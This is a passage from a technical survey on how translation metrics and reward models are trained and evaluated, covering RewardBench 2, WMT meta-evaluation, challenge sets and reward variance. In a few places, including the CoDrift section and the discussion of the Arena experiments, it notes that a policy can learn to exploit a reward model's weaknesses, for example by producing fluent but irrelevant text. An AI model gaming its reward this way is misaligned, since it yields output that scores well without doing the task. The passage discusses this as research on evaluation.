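Reinforcement learning can also teach a scorer to predict ratings. *MERIT* (2026) describes a scorer that is rewarded for reproducing experts' scores of translations between Chinese and less widely used languages. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example for translations from English into Malayalam, a language of southern India. Three people rated each of 5,000 translations from 0 to 100 and added a short remark about any errors. One source sentence says a tax will make train travel more expensive in air-conditioned and first class. The translation leaves out the classes, and one annotator wrote, "Missed some parts".

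The researchers trained small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, to write an explanation, name the types of error and give a score. For each translation, the model produces four such responses. In the best set-up, the reward for a response is a weighted sum of four parts:

- 30% depends on the distance from the average human score, as 1 − |predicted − human|/100
- 30% depends on whether the predicted score falls in the same band as the human one, such as 51 to 70, with partial credit for near misses
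- 25% is the number of error types in both the predicted and the correct list, divided by the number in either
- 15% depends on the format

Suppose people gave the train translation 60 on average, and the model predicts 70 and names two error types, one of them correct. The reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.845. With GRPO, adding a constant to all four rewards would change nothing. But if the model added 20 points to all its predicted scores, most of its rewards would change, so its scores stay tied to the human scale. A scorer's scale therefore depends on what it is rewarded for in training, and reinforcement learning can produce an absolute scale.

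The main result is a rank correlation of 0.571 with human scores, compared with 0.474 for CometKiwi, a leading metric that needs no reference. The comparison is unfair because the new model's prompt included the annotators' remarks, which CometKiwi did not receive. With the remarks, DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, reached 0.562 without any special training, and its difference from the new model is not statistically significant. People who have already read a translation and described its errors could also score it, so a metric that needs their remarks saves little work.

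The results without such hints are much weaker, though more relevant to everyday use. For Malayalam, the correlation was 0.241 with reinforcement learning and 0.277 with ordinary fine-tuning on scores and explanations. Reinforcement learning also did slightly worse for Tamil, but better for Marathi and Hindi. Sindhujan and colleagues show that a small model can make good use of human remarks, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is generally better for training a translation metric.

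### Base model, data and number of epochs

Developers also have to choose a base model, a dataset and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares these choices by training 120 Bradley–Terry reward models and scoring them on the paper's own benchmark. In that benchmark, a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score about 25%.

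The training data came from two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the best average score for each combination.

| Base model | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
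| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

The smaller Skywork mix gave better averages than the Tulu mix, and using both was better still, but results varied widely by subject. With the Llama model, the Tulu mix scored 75.4 on factual accuracy and the Skywork mix 62.5, while the Skywork mix was better on safety and staying on topic. A developer who cares about one kind of task should look at the scores for that task. Using a random part of either mix made the results worse, so the Skywork mix's advantage probably comes from how its pairs were selected, not from its smaller size.

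The base model's earlier training mattered at least as much as the data. Trained on both mixes, the raw version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions scored 72.8. The 70-billion-parameter version scored only 3.3 points higher than that. Strengths in particular subjects also carried over. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is good at mathematics, scored 71.6 on mathematics as a reward model, compared with 69.9 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

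Reward-model developers have usually trained for one epoch to avoid overfitting, where the model memorizes the training pairs instead of learning a general preference. In four of the five set-ups in these experiments, two epochs gave a higher average than one, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. In the fifth, which had the highest learning rate, the average fell from 55.6 after one epoch to 52.9 after two and 49.8 after three. Three epochs never gave the best average. Two epochs are worth trying, but only with a moderate learning rate.

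Small differences in these results mean little, because Malik and colleagues report the best of several runs and chose it using the benchmark itself. Since the scores are noisy, picking the highest makes each figure somewhat too optimistic. This could explain the half-point gap between Qwen and Llama with both mixes, but the 7.9-point gap between the two Llama versions is too large to explain this way.

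The choice of base model also introduces a bias. On 977 prompts, reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The bias remained in a comparison limited to reward models trained on the same data.

### What carries over

Most of these choices apply to both metrics and reward models. Developers of both have the same reasons to start from a strong base model and to combine datasets with different strengths. Metric developers should also check whether a metric overrates output from models related to its base model. MetricX-25, for example, is built on Gemma 3 and might overrate translation systems built on Gemma, although Juraska and colleagues did not test this. Gehrmann adds that both fields need small, fast scorers, so methods for training a small model to match a large one are useful to both.

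Artificial bad examples should help reward models at least as much as metrics. A metric will rarely have to score a fluent translation that has nothing to do with its source, but a policy may learn to produce such translations if the reward model overrates them. These examples are also easier to make for a reward model, which only needs the bad output to be labelled worse than the good one, whereas MetricX needs a numerical score for each.

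Some metrics need an absolute scale, while reward models can do without one, so a scorer trained on ratings can switch roles more easily than one trained only on preference pairs. The differences between its scores can be used for training and selection, although they may not be accurate enough when outputs are close in quality. Gehrmann suggests that reward-model developers may be missing out by relying mainly on pairwise judgments. A scorer trained only on preference pairs can still rank systems on shared prompts, because its offset for each prompt cancels out. It also needs absolute ratings to give a single output a meaningful score, preferably during training, when they can still correct those offsets.

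## Testing an evaluation metric

After training a metric, developers need to check whether its scores agree with people's on outputs it was not trained on. Researchers call this meta-evaluation. WMT runs the best-known example every year. The organizers collect many systems' translations of the same source texts, have both people and metrics score them, and measure how well each metric's scores agree with people's. At the system level, they check whether the metric ranks systems as people do. At the segment level, they check whether its scores for individual translations, each a sentence or, more recently, a paragraph, agree with people's.

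### Agreement on whole systems

The simplest system-level measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order. It treats near-ties like any other pair. If people find system X better than system Y by a hair's breadth and the metric prefers Y by a hair's breadth, the metric loses the whole point. WMT therefore switched in 2024 to soft pairwise accuracy (SPA):

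SPA = 1 − the average of |p_H − p_M| over all pairs of systems.

Here p_H is the p-value from the human scores and p_M is the p-value from the metric's scores. Each is the probability of seeing a lead for X at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were interchangeable. A value near 0 is strong evidence that X is better, a value near 1 favors Y, and a value near 0.5 means the scores don't clearly favor either system.

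Suppose X and Y have translated the same four sentences. The table shows X's score minus Y's.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Total | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 5 | 20 | −5 | 30 | 3/16 ≈ 0.19 |
| Metric | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1/16 ≈ 0.06 |

If the systems were interchangeable, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign, which gives 16 equally likely combinations. With the human scores, three of them produce a total of 30 or more, so the p-value is 3/16 = 0.1875. With the metric's scores, only the observed combination reaches 0.17, so the p-value is 1/16 = 0.0625. This pair of systems therefore contributes 1 − |0.1875 − 0.0625| = 0.875 to the average. If all four of the metric's differences had favored Y, its p-value would have been 1 and the pair would have contributed only 0.19. Real test sets have too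 many combinations to list, so the software tries a random sample.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) object in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that SPA is only a heuristic, because a p-value is neither the size of a difference nor a calibrated probability. SPA also depends on the size of the test set. With enough segments, almost every p-value moves close to 0 or 1, and SPA turns into ordinary pairwise accuracy. In practice the two measures usually give similar results. When Lavie and colleagues applied both to the 2025 WMT metrics, no metric's two scores differed by more than 0.033, but SPA sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups and pairwise accuracy into only 10.

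### Agreement on single translations

At the segment level, WMT compares only translations of the same source text, which it calls grouping by item. A metric therefore can't do better on the test by detecting which texts are hard to translate. This is the part of metric testing closest to ranking responses to the same prompt, which matters most for a reward model.

The metric gets a pair right if it puts the two translations in the same order as the human rater, or if both give a tie. Most metrics produce long decimals and almost never give an exact tie, so WMT uses tie calibration. It counts score differences below a threshold as ties, and chooses the threshold for each metric that gives the highest accuracy. Suppose a rater gives three translations of one text 90, 90 and 70, and a metric gives them 0.84, 0.83 and 0.60. Without calibration, the metric is right on two of the three pairs.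 With a threshold of 0.02 it is right on all three, and with 0.3 it is right on only one.

Neither SPA nor this accuracy tests the absolute score, since adding 0.2 to every score would change neither result. In 2026 WMT added a task that does test it, finding error-free translations, which requires a pass mark. The organizers measure success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, if 90% of translations contained errors, a program that always answered "contains errors" would be right 90% of the time.

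### The 2025 results

The 2025 evaluation covered 16 language pairs: English into 13 languages, Czech into German and Ukrainian, and Japanese into Chinese. Raters used MQM for Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean and ESA for the rest. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and transcripts of speech. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics, including 12 general-purpose LLMs prompted for a score without examples. The table shows average results for the 14 language pairs with references.

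| Metric | How it works | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3 with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares word meanings with a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts character sequences shared with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
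| BERTScore | Compares word meanings with a reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings, uses a reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems. The top three metrics on single translations were YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which were never trained on human ratings, and chrF, a formula from 2015 that uses no neural network. Trained metrics had usually done best in other recent years, and Lavie and colleagues call for further analysis. They had chosen source texts for their difficulty, the segments were longer and therefore fewer, and the languages and the quality of the translations varied more than before. Some of the translation systems had also been tuned to COMET or similar metrics, which lowered those metrics' agreement with people.

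The segment-level comparison is also unfair to the LLM judges, because none of the 12 received a reference. With a reference, as in TASER-Ref, o3's accuracy rose from 0.499 to 0.549, within one percentage point of YiSi-1's.

Ties are probably another reason for the judges' poor results. One control in the test gives every translation of a text the same score, so it is right only when the human rater also gave a tie. Its accuracy was 0.193, so raters gave ties in about 19% of pairs. A metric that never gave ties and ordered translations at random would get half of the other 81% right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 235B and Command A all scored lower than that, even though they ranked whole systems well. It is hard to see how they could do both unless they gave the same score to many translations that raters scored differently. Tie calibration can't fix this, because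 it adds ties but never removes them.

Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176, lower than it would have scored by declaring every pair a tie. Tie calibration should prevent a score that low, so missing scores or another technical problem may have affected a few results.

An accuracy of 0.55 is close to what human annotators achieve. *Hy-MT3* compares ten annotators with a gold standard that translation experts made by revising the annotators' scores. On pairs of translations of the same text, the annotators agreed with the gold standard 54.7% of the time on average, and the best annotator agreed 61.3% of the time. The comparison is rough because the texts and the treatment of ties may differ from WMT's.

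References help a metric only if they are good. In English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, human raters ranked the reference below several machine translations. On average, system-level agreement was 0.163 lower for YiSi-1 and 0.152 lower for chrF in these pairs than in pairs where the reference was clearly the best translation. Most of the metrics that did better in the pairs with poor references were LLM judges that didn't use references.

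Lavie and colleagues also estimated what size of score difference is meaningful. A gap of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant on BLEU, but the gap has to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference in the same direction. For COMET-22, the corresponding gaps are 0.0041 and 0.017. A paper that reports a significant gain of one BLEU point may well be describing an improvement that people wouldn't notice.

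Marking errors was much harder than scoring. The best automatic system had an average F1 score of 13.5% for overlap with the human marks, while a second human rater reached 47.5% on the 14 language pairs that had one. These results may already be out of date. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents a family of LLM-based evaluators called ORBIT and reports that the strongest version finds error spans as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost.

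### The 2026 results

A year later, LLM judges led at both levels. *Hy-MT3* reproduces some of the official results, which are averages over eight language pairs.

| Metric | System level (SPA) | Segment level (correlation of differences) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
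| CometKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

LLMs may have overtaken the older metrics within a year partly because the organizers changed the segment-level measure, and not only because the models were newer. For pairs of translations of the same text, the new measure correlates the difference in human scores with the difference in metric scores. A tie now counts as a difference of zero, which lowers the correlation only slightly when the human scores are also close. If ties were the LLM judges' main problem in 2025, this change alone would have helped them considerably.

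According to WMT, professionals wrote the 2025 references from scratch, while the 2026 references were machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected. This change may have hurt metrics that rely on references. The language pairs and the rating method were also partly new, so the two years' figures are not directly comparable.

The strong results may not be limited to the largest commercial models. The organizers' report is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference program on the website Machine Translate. Tencent, which published *Hy-MT3*, also ran its own rubric-based metric on the test data and reports a segment-level result of 0.744, only slightly better than the 0.736 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which this version of the metric runs on.

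### Challenge sets

A metric can have high average agreement despite serious faults if the test data rarely trigger them. A challenge set is a collection of examples designed to expose a particular fault. At WMT, research teams submit these sets, the metrics' developers score them without knowing the intended answers, and the teams then analyze the scores.

CoDrift, one of the four sets from 2025, contains 3,326 translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. MetricX, ReMedy and CometKiwi often gave them high scores. Such text is rare in ordinary translations, but a policy trained with one of these metrics as its reward could learn to produce it.

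GAMBIT+ tests for gender bias. Each of its source texts mentions an occupation without specifying the person's gender, and has two translations that differ only in gender, as with "el médico" and "la médica" for "the doctor" in Spanish. An unbiased metric should score both about equally. All the metrics analyzed showed a significant difference, from less than 4% on a normalized scale for some to more than 100% for one. Most preferred the masculine version, but often favored the feminine one for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

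On a set covering 11 language pairs with African languages, the metrics' correlations with human ratings were mostly below 0.4, and only about 0.1 for Portuguese–Emakhuwa. The simple metric chrF did about as well there as MetricX-25. The last set included odd cases, such as empty translations and text in the wrong language, and some metrics gave these unexpected scores.

Text in the wrong language was a problem in the main test too. Some systems answered in standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic, or wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues checked whether metrics could find the translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater reached an F1 score of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, MetricX-25 49% and chrF 17%.

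A challenge set shows that a fault exists, and usually how large it is on the chosen examples. It can't show how often the fault will matter in practice, because the examples are deliberately unusual. WMT leaves these results out of its official ranking, which seems right for a contest. They are still useful to a developer choosing a metric for one job. For example, a hospital that translates patient leaflets may care more about whether a metric catches irrelevant text than about a point of average accuracy.

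### Controls with missing information

WMT also checks its own test by including two "sentinel" metrics, one that receives only the source text and one that receives only the translation. Neither has the information needed to judge whether the translation is faithful to the source, so if either does well, the test rewards something else.

The source-only sentinel, which can't tell systems apart, had an SPA of 0.509 in 2025. A useless metric therefore gets about 0.5, so COMET-22's 0.709 is less impressive than it looks. For Egyptian Arabic, the same sentinel reached an F1 score of 76% at finding very bad translations, presumably because its threshold flagged every translation, which gives that score when about 61% are bad. Claude 4 reached 77% and GPT-4.1 84%, so even the good results there are only a little better than flagging everything.

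The source-only sentinel ranked low throughout, as it should, but the translation-only sentinel had a segment-level accuracy of 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1, and beat CometKiwi at both levels. Lavie and colleagues nevertheless say that the sentinels ranked low throughout. Bad translations are often clumsy, so a metric can learn a good deal from the wording alone. If a metric does worse than the translation-only control, its results are not evidence that it uses the source at all.

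### How the choice of systems changes the winner

A metric's result depends on which systems are in the test. One reason is that MQM scores combine adequacy errors, which change the meaning, with fluency errors, which make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. The kind of error that varies more between the systems largely determines the human ranking, and so which metrics agree with it.

| | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
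|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| System B | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| System C | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The systems here differ much more in adequacy than in fluency, so people rank them A, B, C. A metric that measured only adequacy would order every pair correctly, but even a perfect measure of fluency alone would get them all wrong.

Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, describe this balance with the number

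β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency),

which is 0.94 for the table. They then give some systems more weight than others to reach a chosen β, while keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. When they applied this to versions of MetricX and xCOMET, a relative of COMET that also marks errors, the order of the metrics changed repeatedly with β on the Chinese–English data from 2023. On the English–German data from 2024, it stayed largely the same.

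New weights help only if the systems vary. Any two systems in the table also have a β of 0.94 between them, so no choice of weights would change the result. Shayegh and Kazemi found a similar problem in the 2024 Japanese–Chinese data, where most pairs of systems had nearly the same balance. They also found that removing systems at random can change the ranking of metrics even when β stays fixed, so fluency is only part of the explanation.

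Nobody knows which mix of systems is right for testing a metric. A publisher of novels may want a metric to give fluency more weight than a manufacturer of medical devices would. Anyone choosing a metric should test it on systems like those they intend to compare, since the metric that won a public contest may only have been the best at scoring that year's systems.

### Correcting a metric with a few human ratings

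Prediction-powered evaluation combines a metric with a small number of human ratings, whereas the aim so far has been to find a metric that people can trust on its own. The combination works even if the metric is biased.

Suppose a metric gives 10,000 of a system's translations an average score of 0.70. People rate another 200, chosen at random, and their average is 0.62. The metric's average for the same 200 is 0.71. The metric therefore scores about 0.09 too high, and the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61.

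The human average of 0.62 was already unbiased, so it may seem that the metric has contributed nothing. What it adds is precision. It scored the 200 outputs 0.01 higher than the 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly better than usual, so the estimate moves down by 0.01. In general,

estimate = H + λ(M_all − M_sample),

where H is the average human score, M_sample is the metric's average on the same outputs, M_all is its average on the large unrated set, and λ determines how strongly to rely on the metric. The example uses λ = 1, and λ = 0 would ignore the metric.

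With the best λ and a very large unrated set, the metric reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the square of its correlation with the human scores. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance by 36%, so 128 human ratings with the metric give as precise an estimate as 200 without it. A metric with a correlation of 0 leaves the variance unchanged.

Gao and colleagues use the method to compare two systems by applying it to the differences between their scores on the same texts, rather than to single scores. They tested it on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024 by repeatedly drawing small samples of human ratings. When they used GEMBA, the GPT-based metric, without human ratings, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from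 human ratings alone.

They also rank metrics by how many human ratings each one saves. For each pair of systems, they calculate the correlation between the human score differences and the metric's score differences across the texts, square it, and average the results over all pairs. They call this average the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. With a metric whose ratio is 0.4, an evaluator needs about 40% fewer rated texts for the same statistical precision. The ratio also separated metrics better than SPA did. In the 2022 English–German data, 412 of the 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly on the ratio, compared with 306 on SPA.

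The resulting order differs substantially from SPA's and is more like the order from segment-level tests. This makes sense because a constant bias toward one system can ruin a metric's own ranking of systems, but human ratings remove that bias. The best metric to use alone may therefore not be the best one to combine with human ratings.

The method requires the rated outputs to be a random sample of the kind of output the evaluator cares about. Both systems should translate the same texts, since using different ones increased the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. With very few ratings, the usual significance test can overstate the significance of a difference. Gao and colleagues offer a more reliable alternative that shuffles the signs, as in the example for SPA.

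### Why the correction does not help a reward

The same correction would not repair a reward that ranks outputs wrongly. Suppose the metric above scores two translations of one sentence 0.75 and 0.72, while people would give them 0.60 and 0.70. Subtracting 0.09 from both scores leaves 0.66 and 0.63, so best-of-N selection still picks the worse translation. Subtracting the same constant from every reward would not change GRPO training either.

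The saving ratio doesn't show whether a metric would make a good reward either. Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so a metric with a correlation of −0.6 saves as many human ratings as one with 0.6. The negative correlation is harmless in an evaluation, because λ becomes negative, but using the metric as a reward would train the policy to prefer worse translations.

A correction can improve a reward only if it differs between outputs for the same prompt, for example by lowering the score of translations that drift off the subject. A single average from 200 ratings doesn't show how the correction should differ between outputs. Learning such a correction from human ratings amounts to training a new scorer.

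## Testing a reward model

A reward model has to rank different outputs for the same prompt, and the outputs that matter most are the ones its policy generates. Developers can test this in three ways, each needing more resources than the last. They can check how often the reward model gives its highest score to the answer labeled best, measure how much answers improve when it is used for best-of-N selection, or train a policy with it and see how good the policy becomes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, warn that accuracy on labeled answers may not match performance in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

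### Accuracy on labeled answers

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, measures accuracy on 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unused questions that real people asked a chatbot. Most earlier benchmarks borrowed prompts from the tests that developers also use to evaluate trained policies, so agreement between benchmark scores and test results could come partly from the shared prompts.

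| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently judged it accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirmed that it obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | It agrees with a majority vote, and the researchers checked it by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that a model should not fulfill |
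| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt, while the wrong answers respond to an altered version |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers |

In every domain but Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the right one highest. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. Malik and colleagues describe each safety prompt as having one answer that declines and three that comply. A reward model that favored refusals would therefore do well on safety, and the domain does not test whether a reward model would make a policy refuse too much.

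The Ties domain also tests the size of the differences between scores. One of its prompts is "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "violet" 2.1 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.5. Every right answer scores higher than the wrong one, which earns one part of the Ties score. The other part requires the margin between the lowest-scoring right answer and the wrong answer to exceed the spread among the right answers. Here the margin is 0.6 and the spread is 0.9, so the reward model fails this part. In training, a switch from "violet" to "red" would raise the reward more than a switch from "brown" to "violet".

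The table shows the top five models in a ranking from the second half of 2025, along with Claude Opus 4, which came tenth. It does not include the newest models.

| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B), LLM judge | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
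| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B), LLM judge | 84.6 | 48.8 | 71.6 | 90.7 | 97.0 | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| PGRM | 79.4 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLM judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, LLM judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

A reward model with 8 billion parameters has a higher average score than two judges about nine times its size. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher than the reward model in mathematics, so the average is probably a poor guide for choosing a scorer for a math tutor.

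The Skywork model also led five other benchmarks, and in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, zhilin123 wondered whether reward modeling was essentially solved. The model's score of 66.3 on precise instructions suggests it is not, and accuracy depends heavily on how hard the examples are. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well 27 judges could tell whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. The leading judges seemed adequate on the full set, but the best one was right less than 70% of the time on the hard cases.

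### Gains from best-of-N selection

Malik and colleagues also measured how well 113 reward models select answers. They used the model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge. For each reward model, they then calculated the test results using only the answers it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. Scores in RewardBench 2's math domain predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

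A close relationship makes sense because best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, which is mostly what the benchmark tests. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. However, the 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation of 0.87 is good evidence that the benchmark separates weak reward models from strong ones, but not that a two-point lead near the top indicates a better reward model.

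The gain from selecting an answer also depends on the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues had two LLM judges choose one answer from 4 to 40 candidates for medical and scientific questions. The average gain over taking a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. These gains are probably inflated, since the judges could see the rubric that the final grader used.

A larger pool can also make the selected answer worse, because it is more likely to contain a bad answer that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues test for this in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), their benchmark for reward models. One part has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from the same model, and a program checked every answer. They plot the quality of the selected answer as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. On programming problems, many reward models eventually selected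 worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

### Full training runs

In their most compute-intensive test, Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Each policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained by DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce weaker policies. Above a moderate level, however, the benchmark score made little difference, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

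Some reward models with even higher scores did much worse. They were mismatched with the policy, most seriously in lineage, the model from which each had been developed. Ai2, the institute behind RewardBench 2, fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B SFT from the same raw Llama model that Meta fine-tuned into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Reward models built on Meta's version trained the Tulu policy poorly. A difference in prompts also hurt, as when a reward model had learned only from the Skywork data but the policy trained on prompts from the Tulu mix. Repeating the mismatched reward models' runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model did not close the gap.

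This makes it risky to choose a reward model by its benchmark score. The best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat the best one built on the Tulu model by 4.6 points. A developer with a Tulu policy who trusted that lead would probably choose the worse reward model for training it. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to a base model from the policy's own lineage.

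The paper doesn't explain why lineage matters so much. In its best-of-N test, the candidates also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, yet benchmark scores still predicted performance well, so the mismatched reward models could apparently rank the starting policy's answers well enough. The problem in training may therefore be the size of their score differences, which best-of-N ignores, or the answers that the policy began to write later. The effect was tested with only one starting policy and one algorithm, so it is also hard to know how general it is.

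### Testing the trained models on real users

Malik and colleagues judged their policies on standard tasks. Frick and colleagues compared nine reward models using the votes of Chatbot Arena users, which makes their comparison more relevant to a public chatbot. All nine had done well on the original RewardBench. Each one scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scored answer became the preferred one in a pair, and a randomly chosen lower-ranked answer became the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, and users cast 12,190 votes over six days.

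The trained models received Arena scores from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained one. The 44-point gap between the highest and lowest scores means the top model would win about 56% of votes against the bottom one. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not always do better. The one with 340 billion parameters came last, and one with 7 billion beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family by 31 points.

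Of the many measures in PPE, accuracy on individual pairs predicted this outcome best, and it worked better with human votes than with program-checked answers. Among the program-checked tests, mathematics was the most informative. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. All nine reward models came from the top of that ranking and differed little on it, which weakens this as evidence against the benchmark.

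Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's worst categories predicted the outcome better than its average. Suppose reward model A is right on 70% of pairs in each of four categories, while B is right on 80% in three and 45% in the fourth. B has the higher average, 71.25%, but in its weak category it would teach the policy the wrong preference more often than the right one. Before comparing categories, the researchers rescaled the scores in each to the same mean and spread, because some categories are harder for every model. Precise instructions are the weakest domain for every model in the table above, so ranking those models by their lowest raw score would compare them only on that domain.

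With the emphasis on weak categories, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score reached 0.80. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval around this figure runs from about 0.29 to 0.96, and the researchers picked this combination after trying many. The evidence that focusing on weak categories helps is more convincing than the exact figure, because it helped with nearly every measure.

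Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any weakness in the reward model, which fits PPO better than their own DPO experiment. In that experiment, the reward models scored only answers from the untrained model, so the policy could not be rewarded for new exploits that emerged during training. Wrong labels in the weak category would be enough to explain the result.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

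Accuracy measures how many pairs a reward model orders correctly, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues study this spread using reward variance, the variance of the rewards for outputs the policy is likely to produce for a given prompt. If these outputs all receive nearly the same reward, the algorithm gets little signal about which outputs to make more likely, and it changes the policy very slowly.

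Suppose a policy generates three outputs with equal probability. Reward model A ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Reward model B scores them far apart but ranks the lower two in the wrong order.

| | True quality | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best output | 0.9 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Middle output | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Worst output | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
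| Reward variance | | 0.0003 | 0.13 |
| Initial rate of improvement | | 0.0011 | 0.024 |

The last row assumes the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per output. Training changes each number at a rate of π(r − r̄), where π is the output's probability, r its reward and r̄ the average reward. True quality, q, then improves at a rate of

Σ π² (r − r̄)(q − q̄).

For A, this is (0.02 × 0.3 + 0 × (−0.1) + (−0.02) × (−0.2))/9 ≈ 0.0011. B is less accurate, but at first it improves the policy 22 times as fast. B will eventually do harm if the choice comes down to the lower two outputs, but by then the policy will have mostly moved to the best one.

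Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for language models, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. Making the variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The same bound applies to raising true quality, so training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

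Multiplying A's rewards by 25 would widen the gaps between neighboring outputs from 0.02 to 0.5. Razin and colleagues therefore put all the reward models in their experiments on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, low variance means that a reward model gives similar scores to this policy's outputs, even if it separates other outputs well. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, so in the example, training with A would be almost as fast as training with B. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, but the theory seems less worrying for algorithms that rescale rewards this way.

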